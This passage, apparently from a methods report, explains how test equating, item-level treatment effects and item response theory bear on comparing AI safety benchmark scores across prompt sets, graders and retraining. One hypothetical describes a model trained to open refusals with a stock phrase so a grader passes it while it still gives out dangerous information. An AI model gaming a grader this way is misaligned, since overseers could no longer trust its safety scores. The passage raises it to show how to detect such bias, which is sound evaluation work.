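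Kolen also describes the statistician Harvey Goldstein's more radical position. Goldstein argued that if some items get easier over the years while others get harder, absolute trends may not mean much, and comparing groups with each other is more useful. On a safety benchmark, this would mean tracking the gap between a treated model and an untreated one on the same current prompts. That gap can be compared across years only if the prompts don't favor one of the models more than they used to.

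### Florida's anchor questions

A later case from Florida went in the opposite direction, and the investigators traced it to the anchor items. *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test* (Geisinger, Foley and colleagues, 2007) examined the state's third-grade reading scores. The share of students rated proficient had been rising by at most a few points a year, then jumped from 67% in 2005 to 75% in 2006 and fell to 69% in 2007.

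Florida linked each year's test to earlier ones with up to 28 anchor questions that didn't count toward students' scores. In 2006 these questions appeared an average of 19.4 positions earlier than when students had last taken them. In 2007 the average shift was 4.6 positions. Questions that moved further forward tended to gain more correct answers, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two changes.

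The extra correct answers on the anchors looked like better reading, so equating raised the scores on the whole test. If reading had improved steadily from 2005 to 2007, about 68% of children would have been proficient in 2006, so about 7 of the 8 points would be false. This estimate is rough because the 2007 anchors had also moved forward, which may have raised that year's figure a little.

Geisinger and colleagues were firmly convinced that the anchors' positions were the most likely explanation for the rise, but they expected some of it to be real. They advised against rescoring the 2006 tests because no formula exists for correcting a change in position. They also noted that increases as large had occurred before, for example in grade 6 and 7 reading in 2006 and grade 4 reading in 2004. Two of those three examples come from the same year as the suspect result, so they are weak evidence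 that such a jump was normal.

The Florida jump was several times a normal year's improvement, so changing a test can move scores as much as real change does. Neither case shows how often this happens, because people investigated both for their implausible results, and Florida's also because the scores fell back a year later. If moving the anchors had raised the proficiency rate by 2 points, officials would probably have taken it for ordinary progress. A developer who replaces a safety test set and sees a believable gain has as little reason to be suspicious.

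### A copy of ImageNet

Machine-learning researchers have sometimes rebuilt an old test set to check whether years of reuse had made its scores misleading. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, was the standard test of image recognition for most of the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set than on the original.

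Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new photographs were slightly harder. If scores had fallen because researchers had spent years choosing designs that happened to do well on the old test set, the newest models should have lost the most. But the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same, and each point of improvement on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one.

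To try to prevent this, they had asked a group of paid workers whether each photograph showed the category on its label, then chosen new photographs with shares of yes answers that matched those of the old ones. When they instead chose photographs with higher shares from the same candidates, accuracy rose sharply. Average accuracy was only about 3 points lower than on the original test for one such version, and about 2 points higher for another. The choice of photographs alone could therefore change the average score by about 14 points.

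Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. The share of workers who say yes is a noisy measure when only about ten of them see each photograph. Suppose a clear photograph gets a yes from 90% of workers and an ambiguous one from 50%. A photograph that gets 7 yeses out of 10 could be either, and which is more likely depends on where it came from. If 80% of the old photographs are clear, then about 66% of the old ones with 7 yeses are clear. If only 40% of the new candidates are clear, then about 25% of the new ones with 7 yeses are clear. Both groups have the same measured share, but if all workers were asked, on average 76% would say yes to the old photographs and 60% to the new ones.

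After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 (± 1.5) points of an average 11.7-point drop. About 70% of the drop therefore came from how the new photographs were selected. Tucker equating adjusts too little for a similar reason. A developer could easily repeat the mistake by matching new prompts to old ones on harmfulness ratings from a few raters.

The remaining drop may be a real weakness in the models. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested five trained people on both sets, after correcting the labels to allow for photographs that show more than one thing. The people were equally accurate on the old and new photographs, while every model did worse on the new ones. Five people are too few to rule out a small difference, but the comparison suggests that sets that are equally hard for people can differ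 in difficulty for models, so human ratings can't guarantee that a new form is equivalent.

### GSM1k and the question of memorization

GSM8k, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems published in 2021, became a standard test for language models. Its problems were on the internet, so models could have seen them in training. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems in the same style, without help from language models.

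GSM1k's creators matched it to GSM8k on the number of steps in each solution, the size of the answers and how often people could solve the problems. They also showed people four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k and asked them to find the odd one out. People picked correctly about 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The first version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 percentage points on the new set, and the revised version lowered that maximum to 8. With sets of this size, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points for a model that solves 60% of the problems, so an 8-point drop is hard to explain by chance for a single model. However, the largest of dozens of measured gaps will tend to overstate the true gap. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

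A uniform difference in difficulty could also produce that last pattern. If GSM1k were 0.3 logits harder for every model, a model that solved 95% of GSM8k would lose less than 2 points, while one that solved 60% would lose more than 7. Small drops among the strongest models are therefore weak evidence of memorization in the others. A better test is whether models with the same score on GSM8k lose different amounts, which a uniform difference in difficulty can't explain. Tests for DIF use the same comparison.

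Zhang and colleagues also tested for memorization more directly by measuring how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8k problems. Models that were more likely to generate this text tended to have larger drops (squared rank correlation 0.36). This supports memorization as part of the explanation but leaves most of the variation unexplained. A model could also do unusually well on GSM8k because its developers trained it on similar problems or picked the version with the best GSM8k score.

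In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the apparent success of an intervention depended on the test set. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain answers. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on MATH-500, a public set of competition problems, by about 29 points, while giving rewards at random raised it by about 21. Shao and colleagues suggested that the training brought out a useful habit the model already had of reasoning by writing computer code.

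Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had already seen the test. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in more than half of cases, but it never did so for problems published after its release. They then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in its training data, and on these only correct rewards produced steady gains. Both explanations could be true, since training could bring out remembered answers as well as useful habits.

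The random-reward experiment used identical prompts for the "before" and "after" scores, so a difference in difficulty between two test forms could not have caused the gain. But even with identical prompts, some items can respond to training differently from others. Wu and colleagues found this by testing the model on the new problems both before and after training.

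## Randomised trials in which the effect depends on the items

Researchers in education and medicine face the same difficulty even in randomized trials, which usually give the best evidence about what an intervention does. Random assignment makes the treated and control groups alike, apart from chance, in everything but the treatment, so any difference in test scores beyond chance must come from the treatment. But researchers don't choose the test questions at random. If a course teaches fractions and the test covers all of fifth-grade math, students may gain a lot on the fractions questions and nothing on the rest. The trial correctly estimates the average gain on that test. A test with twice the proportion of fractions questions would show about twice the gain, and that estimate would also be correct.

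A developer who runs the same prompts on a model before and after retraining is in a similar position. The comparison can show clearly that retraining changed the score on those prompts without showing how it would affect scores on others.

### An average effect plus an item-specific part

Gilbert and several coauthors have developed a model that separates the two parts. In *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) write it in a form equivalent to this:

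log-odds of passing = θ − b + (β + ζ)T

T is 1 for treated test takers and 0 for the others, and θ is the ability a test taker would have without treatment. β is the treatment's average effect over items. ζ (zeta), the item-specific treatment effect, is the amount by which the effect on one item differs from that average. In the model, ζ varies across items with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. If β is 0.3 logits and σ is 0.4, about 95% of items have effects between −0.5 and 1.1, and the treatment makes nearly a quarter of all items harder.

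The item-specific part of the treatment effect, ζ, is the same thing as uniform DIF. On average over the items, treatment moves a test taker's ability from θ to θ + β. On an item of difficulty b, the treated person's log-odds of passing are θ + β − b + ζ, while an untreated person whose ability is already θ + β has log-odds of θ + β − b. The two have equal ability, but their log-odds differ by ζ, whatever that ability is. Since assignment was random, the treatment must have caused the difference.

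Setting the mean of ζ to 0 is the same as the mean rule from the discussion of anchors, so β is the effect on the average item in the test. β equals the effect on the underlying trait only if the item-specific parts of the effect cancel out.

### Antidepressants and the Hamilton scale

Gilbert and colleagues applied the model to 24 trials that compared SSRIs, a widely used class of antidepressant, with a placebo. Clinicians rated patients on the 17-item Hamilton scale, which covers symptoms such as low mood, insomnia and weight loss. The analysis includes only the 5,313 of the 8,262 patients who had ratings after six weeks. Leaving out the others weakens the protection random assignment gives against bias, because people drop out of trials over side effects or because a drug isn't working.

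On average, the drugs lowered the log-odds of a worse rating by 0.204. The standard deviation of the effect across items was 0.18, nearly as large as the average. For a similar symptom that the scale doesn't include, the 95% prediction interval ran from −0.58 (a large improvement) to 0.17 (a moderate worsening).

Allowing for this variation nearly doubled the standard error of the average effect, from 0.027 to 0.052. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, give the formula:

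standard error = √(V + σ²/I)

V is the squared standard error from a model with the same effect on every item, and I is the number of items. Here √(0.027² + 0.18²/17) is about 0.05. More patients would reduce V, but only more items can reduce σ²/I.

Six of the 17 items form a subscale: depressed mood, guilt, work and activities, slowed thought and movement, psychological anxiety, and general bodily symptoms. The drugs' average effect per item was about −0.38 on these six and −0.11 on the other eleven. The six items therefore accounted for about 65% of the total effect, and the split between the two groups explained half of the variance in the item effects. With the same drugs and patients, using only the six-item version would make the average effect per item nearly twice as large. The subscale is older than SSRIs, so its items were probably not chosen to favour them.

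### What goes wrong when the analysis ignores item variation

In simulations, Gilbert and colleagues set the true average effect at 0.2 logits and varied σ from 0 to 0.4, with 300 to 1,000 patients and 8 to 20 items. Ignoring the item variation barely changed the average estimate, but it made standard errors up to 50% too small. When a standard error is half what it should be, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only about 67% of the time.

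A second set of simulations produced false interactions, in which a treatment seems to work better for some people than for others. They appear when the treatment's effects on individual items are correlated with the items' difficulty. Take three items with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, and a treatment that makes the easiest one easier by 1 logit, doesn't change the middle one and makes the hardest one harder by 1 logit. For a weak test taker with an ability of −2, the expected total rises from 0.64 to 0.86. For a strong one with an ability of 2, it falls from 2.36 to 2.14. The treatment appears to help the weak and harm the strong, although it changed each item's difficulty by the same amount for both. Item responses are needed to distinguish this from a treatment that really does work better for weak test takers, because the total score is not enough. In the simulations, the bias disappeared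 when the model allowed for item effects and their correlation with difficulty.

This correction made little difference in the antidepressant data. It moved the estimated interaction between treatment and initial severity from −0.015 to −0.024, and neither estimate was statistically significant. A developer who reports that a safety method works best on the least safe models should still check whether the method only fixed the easiest prompts.

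A weakness of the model is that it assumes each item's effect is the same for every test taker. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) tested a related item response model on simulated data with a true average effect of 2. That model recovered the effect when it was constant, but its estimates were substantially biased when the effect varied even mildly between people.

### How often trials have uneven effects

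Gilbert, Himmelsbach and coauthors collected item-level data on 73 outcomes from 46 trials in education, economics and health. The treatment effect varied between items by a statistically significant amount for 46 of the 73 outcomes. In the most extreme case, allowing for this variation made the standard error more than four times as large, which is like losing 15 out of every 16 participants.

How much the effect varies across items depends a lot on what the intervention does. A trial of face masks in Bangladesh found nearly the same effect on every COVID-19 symptom, as one would expect if masks work by preventing infection. In a trial of a reading program for American first graders, the effect on one word of a 24-word vocabulary test, "settle," was more than 3 standard deviations. The average effect was about 0.5, and would fall to about 0.4 without that word. The lessons reportedly hadn't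 taught "settle" directly, so reading the course materials wouldn't have identified it as the outlier.

These estimates come from a Rasch model, in which differences in discrimination can look like uneven effects. If treatment raises ability by 0.5, an item with a discrimination of 0.3 gains 0.15 logits and one with a discrimination of 3 gains 1.5, even without any DIF. Gilbert and colleagues refitted their data, allowing discrimination to vary between items, and got similar or larger values of σ in most cases. The problem could be worse for safety benchmarks, where discrimination varies about tenfold.

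In *Heterogeneity of item-treatment interactions masks complexity and generalizability in randomized controlled trials*, Ahmed, Bertling and colleagues (2023) analyzed 84 tests from 15 education trials in low- and middle-income countries. In one case, a single item produced nearly 40% of the measured effect. For each test, they simulated 5,000 new sets of responses, drawing the item effects at random from those they had estimated. Among the significant results, 41% could have been zero once they accounted for this variation in item effects. That share is probably a little too high, because the estimated item effects contain sampling error and so vary more than the true ones.

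### Tests written by the people running the trial

Education researchers have long known that interventions show larger effects when their evaluators write the tests. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, cite two reviews of school programs in which effects on researcher-made tests were larger by 0.30 standard deviations in math and 0.27 in science. Whether researchers made the test was more strongly related to effect size than any other feature of the studies' methods, including whether they used random assignment.

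Researcher-made tests can exaggerate an effect if they reuse material that only the treated group has seen. Independent tests can understate it, because they may cover a lot that the program wasn't meant to teach. Similarly, a developer who writes both the safety training data and the test prompts risks overstating the effect of the training, while one who relies on a broad public benchmark may understate it.

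Halpin and Gilbert devised a test of whether a reported effect depends too much on the particular items. It doesn't look for DIF item by item, since the effects of DIF may cancel out, and dropping awkward items after a trial would look suspicious anyway. It compares two estimates of the effect on the trait:

1. Fit the two-parameter model separately to the treated and control groups. For each item, take the difference in log-odds between an average member of each group and divide it by the item's discrimination in the control group. If treatment affects only the trait, the result is the same for every item, apart from sampling error.
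2. Average the item effects. This is the naive estimate.
3. Average them again, with less weight on outliers. An item's weight is (1 − (u/k)²)², where u is its distance from the current estimate and k is about two standard errors of its effect. An item halfway to the cut-off gets a weight of 0.56, and an item beyond it gets 0. Recalculate the estimate and the weights until they settle. This is the robust estimate.
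4. Divide the difference between the two estimates by its standard error.

Suppose eight of ten items have an effect of 0.2 and the other two have an effect of 1.2. The naive estimate is 0.4. If the two outliers are beyond the cut-off, the robust estimate is 0.2. With a standard error of 0.08, the difference of −0.2 is statistically significant, so the reported effect depends heavily on two items.

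The robust estimate tracks the most common item effect, so, like the median, it fails when most items are biased by the same amount. If seven of the ten items had an effect of 1.2 because students had seen them in class, the robust estimate would be 1.2 and the naive estimate 0.9. In simulations with 16 items and 500 people per group, the test still often detected that item effects differed when more than half the items were biased in the same direction. But the difference between the two estimates had changed sign, so it no longer showed the direction of the bias.

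Halpin and Gilbert applied the test to 34 datasets from 22 education trials. The two estimates differed significantly in 8 datasets, 3 of which came from a single study. Effects were 0.30 standard deviations larger on researcher-made tests than on independent ones, and controlling for the size of the difference between the estimates reduced this gap to 0.16. This reduction probably overstates how much of the gap DIF explains, because the naive estimate is part of the difference, and the two would tend to rise together even if DIF had nothing to do with who wrote the test. The sample was also small, with only 11 independent tests, about half from one publication.

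A larger analysis, Gilbert and Soland's *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (2026), explained much less of the gap. It covered 54 outcomes from 32 trials. The average effect was 0.10 standard deviations on independent tests and 0.24 on researcher-made ones. The standard deviation of item effects averaged 0.10 on the independent tests and 0.20 on the researcher-made ones, but controlling for this variation reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12. If a whole test matches the program closely, scores can rise more on every item without any item standing out, and neither method would detect that. Most of the comparisons were also between different trials, which may have differed in other ways.

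A developer with only two models could approximate Halpin and Gilbert's comparison by running each prompt many times on both models, calculating each prompt's change in log-odds, and comparing the plain average of these changes with their robust average. A large difference would mean that a minority of prompts accounts for much of the reported gain.

### The same intervention on two random test sets

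Item-specific effects make an intervention look stronger on one test set than on another even if the sets are equally hard. Suppose a developer draws two random sets of 25 prompts from a large pool, and σ is 0.4 logits. The average effect on each set has a standard error of 0.4/√25, or 0.08, from the choice of prompts alone. The standard error of the difference between the two estimated effects is

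√(0.08² + 0.08²) = 0.11

About 95% of such differences would fall within 0.22 logits of zero. In the opening example, retraining had an effect of only 0.13 to 0.15 logits. At a pass rate near 75%, 0.11 logits is about 2 percentage points.

Using more prompts would reduce this standard error, to 0.06 with 100 in each set and to 0.03 with 400. Running each prompt a thousand times wouldn't reduce it, and neither would knowing exactly how hard each prompt was for the old model.

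The calculation assumes that prompts are drawn at random, but a revised benchmark often has a different mix of topics. If retraining raises the log-odds by 0.9 on weapons prompts and 0.1 on all others, the average effect is 0.26 when weapons prompts make up 20% of the set and 0.42 when they make up 40%. Adding more prompts won't shrink that difference of 0.16 unless the mix changes too.

Without item-level results, a reader can still calculate how uneven the effects would have to be to make a reported gain non-significant. Gilbert and colleagues rearrange their formula to give

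σ = √(I × ((β/1.96)² − V))

On a 20-item test, a gain of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1 would stop being significant at the 5% level if the effect's standard deviation across items reached 0.52, which is within the range found in real trials. On a 200-item test the threshold would be 1.64, so the same result would be much safer.

A developer who claims only that the score rose on these 200 prompts can leave this error out, but one who claims that the model became safer should include it, because that claim also covers prompts that aren't on the test. Psychologists often leave it out. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), which covers 889 datasets, treats the items as fixed throughout and warns that its figures are probably optimistic for generalizing to other items.

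### Measurement bias or a real feature of the treatment

Researchers disagree about what it means when a treatment affects some items more than others. Halpin and Gilbert treat item-specific effects as a threat to a trial's conclusions, because by definition these effects don't carry over to other tests of the same trait. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and coauthors argue that some items may really be more sensitive to a treatment, and that this can help explain how the treatment works. The two views overlap, since Halpin and Gilbert also accept that item-specific effects can be scientifically interesting. Gilbert is an author of both papers.

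Medicine has a similar dispute over "response shift," in which an illness or treatment changes what a question means to the patient. Seriously ill people sometimes rate their quality of life higher than healthy people do, perhaps because they judge it by a different standard. *Formal definitions of measurement bias and explanation bias* (2009) distinguishes two views of response shift, as bias in measuring change and as bias in explaining it. The higher rating is a faulty measurement on the first view, whereas on the second the patient's adjustment may be a genuine change that researchers have attributed to the wrong cause.

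The antidepressant results fit either account. SSRIs may relieve low mood and guilt more than they relieve insomnia or poor appetite, in which case the uneven effects are real. But SSRIs can also cause insomnia, loss of appetite, stomach trouble and sexual problems, all of which the Hamilton scale counts as symptoms of depression. Näslund (2023), in *Symptom-level effects of SSRIs in depression studies in a large-scale study programme*, warns that total scores can misrepresent a drug for this reason. The full scale would then understate how well SSRIs treat depression. It could also overstate the effect of mirtazapine, an antidepressant that helps people sleep and increases their appetite.

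One way to distinguish the two accounts is to measure the suspected side effect separately. *Is the total score of the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale affected* (Østergaard, 2023) describes a study of 4,647 patients that tested whether side-effect ratings rise and fall with Hamilton ratings. Gilbert and colleagues cite evidence that side effects are correlated with the matching Hamilton items. The correlation alone doesn't show which account is right, since a patient whose depression causes insomnia might report it on both scales. Evidence from healthy volunteers is more convincing because they get some of the same side effects from SSRIs and have no depression that could be causing them.

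Researchers can also separate the parts of a treatment. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) proposes splitting group membership into a component that is relevant to the trait and one that isn't. This is difficult with attributes like gender but fairly easy with training data. Suppose safety training teaches a model both to recognize weapons requests and to open every refusal with a stock phrase, and the grader checks for that phrase. The developer could train one copy on the phrase alone, using harmless examples, and another on weapons requests with varied refusals. If the first copy shows most of the extra gain on weapons prompts but still gives out the dangerous information, the gain is measurement bias. If the second copy shows the extra gain under a grader that reads the whole response, the model has become safer on weapons.

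## Whether safety benchmarks share a scale

When a developer replaces one safety benchmark with another, every test item changes. Both benchmarks may consist of harmful requests and report a percentage of safe responses, but a score on one can substitute for a score on the other only if both measure much the same trait.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether their eight safety benchmarks share a scale. They started with 5,255 items and kept 5,067 after dropping unanswered items and those on which every model got the same result. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each language model eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 language models with a valid score for every item, to look for a few underlying traits that could produce the correlations between abilities. One trait explained 47% of the variance in abilities,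 two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

The three traits are called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. It is fairly certain that there is more than one trait, but less certain that there are three. In an analysis that worked directly from the item responses, a model with two traits scored best on one standard criterion.

The groupings don't always match the benchmarks' descriptions. Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse, fell into the same group as TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The trait those two shared had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).

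### What a correlation of 0.89 allows

The last column of this table shows how much knowing a model's ability on one benchmark reduces the uncertainty about its ability on the other. It uses the formula behind the 0.866 minimum for concordances.

| Benchmarks | Correlation of abilities | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (both harmful requests) | 0.89 | 54% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) and Health-ORSC (health questions) | 0.58 | 19% |
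| AHB (harmful requests) and TruthfulQA | −0.56 | 17% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests) and either HarmBench or SORRY-Bench | −0.67 to −0.77 | 26% to 36% |

Only HarmBench and SORRY-Bench meet the minimum. A conversion table between them is defensible for models like these 134, but it would be a concordance rather than an equating, so scores on the two benchmarks would not be interchangeable.

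It would still be imprecise for a single model. Each benchmark's abilities have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the simplest link treats an ability of 1 on HarmBench as an ability of 1 on SORRY-Bench. With a correlation of 0.89, the gap between a model's two abilities has a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1 − 0.89)) = 0.47

A developer who tested an unchanged model on HarmBench and later on SORRY-Bench could easily see a gain or loss of half a unit. That is enough to hide an effect as small as the gain of about 0.3 in ability on HarmBench from the narrowly targeted system prompts.

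The correlation also describes differences between models, while an intervention changes a single model. Height and weight are correlated among adults, but a diet changes only weight. Similarly, training on requests that resemble HarmBench's could raise a model's HarmBench score but barely change its SORRY-Bench score, even though the two benchmarks rank existing models in much the same order.

### When a switch reverses the score

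OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look dangerous, and a model passes by answering them. Its scores correlate negatively with those on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. A model that scores one standard deviation above average on HarmBench would be expected to score about 0.7 standard deviations below average on OR-Bench-Hard. If a developer made a model stricter and reported HarmBench before the change and OR-Bench-Hard after it, the result could look like a loss of safety.

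Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes it run in the same direction as the other two benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the three benchmarks with and without the reversal, then tried to reproduce the models' ranking from 25 items. The rank correlation was 0.79 without the reversal and 0.96 with it. The reversed version is a much more coherent measure of strictness, but refusing harmless requests raises a model's score, so a higher score isn't necessarily better.

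The trade-off between the two kinds of refusal doesn't always appear, either. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones (−0.03). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so chance alone doesn't easily explain the difference from −0.7. The method may explain part of the difference, because Hasan and Biswas correlated raw rates. Several models almost never complied with harmful prompts, so a few permissive models have a large influence on the result.

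Some models did well on both measures, while others did badly on both. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones. The Indian model Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. A conversion from HarmBench to OR-Bench-Hard that worked for one group of models could therefore be badly wrong for another, which would be a failure of population invariance.

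A larger collection of benchmarks also supports the trade-off. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and kept 48 for analysis. Models that scored higher on refusal again tended to score lower on answering harmless requests.

Desai and colleagues also checked whether two separate traits predicted held-out responses better than one shared trait. They measured prediction with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of passes from fails. Using two traits raised AUC by 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks, and by 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal. But their one-trait model can't represent a trait that raises scores on one benchmark and lowers them on the other, so some of the 0.062 may come from that reversal and not from a second trait.

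HarmBench and SORRY-Bench probably agree more closely than most pairs of safety benchmarks. When Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the concept they were meant to measure, safety benchmarks in the same group often correlated weakly, and some correlated negatively. They point out that a concept like bias may have several distinct parts, so these results don't necessarily mean the benchmarks are badly made.

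### Different traits within one benchmark

Even a single benchmark can contain items that measure different things. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an item response model that allows for several traits at once. The institute fitted it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten of them about safety. Two main traits emerged, even though the institute had not labeled the benchmarks by subject. It identified these as safety and general reasoning.

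WildJailbreak has 2,250 prompts, of which 250 are harmless. Performance on the harmful prompts mostly followed the safety trait, while performance on the harmless ones was more closely associated with reasoning. Suppose retraining raises a model's pass rate on the harmful prompts from 70% to 80% and lowers it on the harmless ones from 90% to 80%. With WildJailbreak's mix, the overall score rises from 72.2% to 80%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, it stays at 80%. Switching from WildJailbreak's mix to the equal one would also raise the original model's score from 72.2% to 80% without any retraining.

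Other benchmarks had similar divisions:

- XSTest, which mixes harmful and harmless requests, had moderate correlations with both traits.
- HarmBench's standard requests followed safety, but its requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, followed it much less.
- BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety.

Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy was closer to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. Training that improved only a model's reasoning could therefore raise its BBQ score, and a developer might report the higher score as a reduction in bias.

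Ai2 acknowledges that the number of traits depends partly on which tests go into the analysis. Six of its 16 benchmarks measure reasoning, so it is unsurprising that reasoning emerged as a trait. The models in its analysis also all date from March 2025 or earlier. Both this analysis and the one with three traits make a single safety scale hard to defend, though neither gives a definitive list of the components of safety.

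### When the grader creates the difference

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues base the trait they call contextual harm on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by looking for fixed strings of text. The moderate correlation between the two might therefore come partly from the grading method. The study scored each benchmark only with its own grader, so the data can't separate the effect of grading from that of a shared trait.

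In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the grading method for five harm benchmarks. They collected responses from 13 open models to all five sets of prompts, then scored every response with all five grading methods. ForbiddenQuestions' own grader classified 97% of the responses to its prompts as unsafe. StrongREJECT's grader classified about 45% of the same responses as unsafe, and JailbreakBench's about 12%.

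Changing the grader generally shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. For a typical model, the rate had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across graders and 9.9 points across prompt sets. The pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive.

Benchmarks also agreed more on some subjects than on others. The rank correlation between different benchmarks averaged 0.84 for fraud and deception but only 0.29 for privacy. A developer might therefore be able to link two benchmarks' scores on fraud prompts but not their total scores.

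Answer format has a similar effect. In the data from Desai and colleagues, a shared format was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared concept of whether two benchmarks would rank models alike. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher on BBQ and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The two forms also used different scoring methods, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

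Gringras also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably a combined score from four safety benchmarks would rank models. The estimate was 0.25, but with only six models its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to show whether the combined score is useless or quite reliable.

### Item estimates from small panels

Linking also requires accurate item parameters, which are hard to get from fewer than 200 models. If every model above some ability happens to pass an item and every model below it fails, the item's best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Many of the items that look most discriminating will therefore look that way only by chance.

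Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by randomly splitting their models in half and fitting each half separately. On AdvBench, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept 28% of it in the second. The corresponding figure for HarmBench was 38%. Regularization, which pulls extreme estimates toward typical values unless the data strongly support them, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

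A loss of about a third still matters for a short test made from those items. An item's information about ability rises with the square of its discrimination, so if the true discriminations were 68% of the estimated ones, the real standard error would be about 1.5 times the reported one. The final estimates should be more stable because they use all the models, not just half.

Errors in discrimination can also create false gains. In the two-parameter model, passing an item with high discrimination counts for more, so two models with the same number of passes can get different ability estimates (*Position*, 2025). If a retrained model passes one more item with an estimated discrimination of 3 and fails one more with a discrimination of 0.5, its number of passes stays the same but its estimated ability rises. Part of that rise is false if the estimate of 3 was too high by chance.

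The fitting software also matters. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on real benchmarks. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable item estimates and rankings if the panel was small or its abilities were far from normally distributed.

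### Ceilings and short tests

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used one of the faster methods on six benchmarks, with panels of 29 to 82 models. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 prompts, 67 of the 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. Their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, so models with nearly equal rates of safe responses were far apart on the ability scale.

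Despite the wider spread, the test measures the highest-scoring models imprecisely. A model that scores 95.7% fails 43 of the 1,000 prompts, while one that scores 99.9% fails only one. If all the prompts were equally hard with a discrimination of 1, the standard error would be about 0.16 logits for the first model and 1 logit for the second. One more unsafe response would lower the second model's estimate by 0.7 logits. Successful safety training pushes models toward this end of the scale, where a small change in responses can look like a large change in ability.

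Spagliardi and colleagues mainly wanted to shorten the benchmarks. Adaptive testing, which chooses each prompt based on the model's answers so far, needed only six of AIR-Bench 2024's 5,694 prompts to rank ten held-out models in almost the same order as the full benchmark (rank correlation 0.91). On HarmBench, 17 random prompts did as well as 17 carefully chosen ones.

Ranking ten different models is much easier than detecting a modest change in one. The difference between two six-item tests would have a standard error of about 0.38 even if every item had a discrimination of 3 and exactly matched the model's ability. The model would have to change by about 0.75, or three-quarters of a typical panel's standard deviation, for the result to be significant. The 25-item test of refusal strictness from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues was off by 4.7 percentage points on held-out models. That error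 is smaller than the 6.2 points for random items, but larger than the 2- or 3-point gain in the opening example.

Adaptive testing also gives the old and retrained models different prompts if their answers differ. A fixed short test is safer for a before-and-after comparison because both models answer the same prompts.

### Whether ability estimates stay comparable

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that an ability estimate, unlike a pass rate, stays on a common scale when models answer different subsets of items. This applies to subsets of one benchmark, since they fitted each benchmark separately. Even there, it depends on several assumptions:

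- The items measure a single trait, or the statistical model includes every trait they measure.
- Among models of equal ability, passing one item doesn't make passing another more likely. Rewordings of the same request could easily break this assumption.
- The item parameters are accurate and on the same scale.
- The parameters are the same for the models under test as for the panel that supplied them, including after an intervention.

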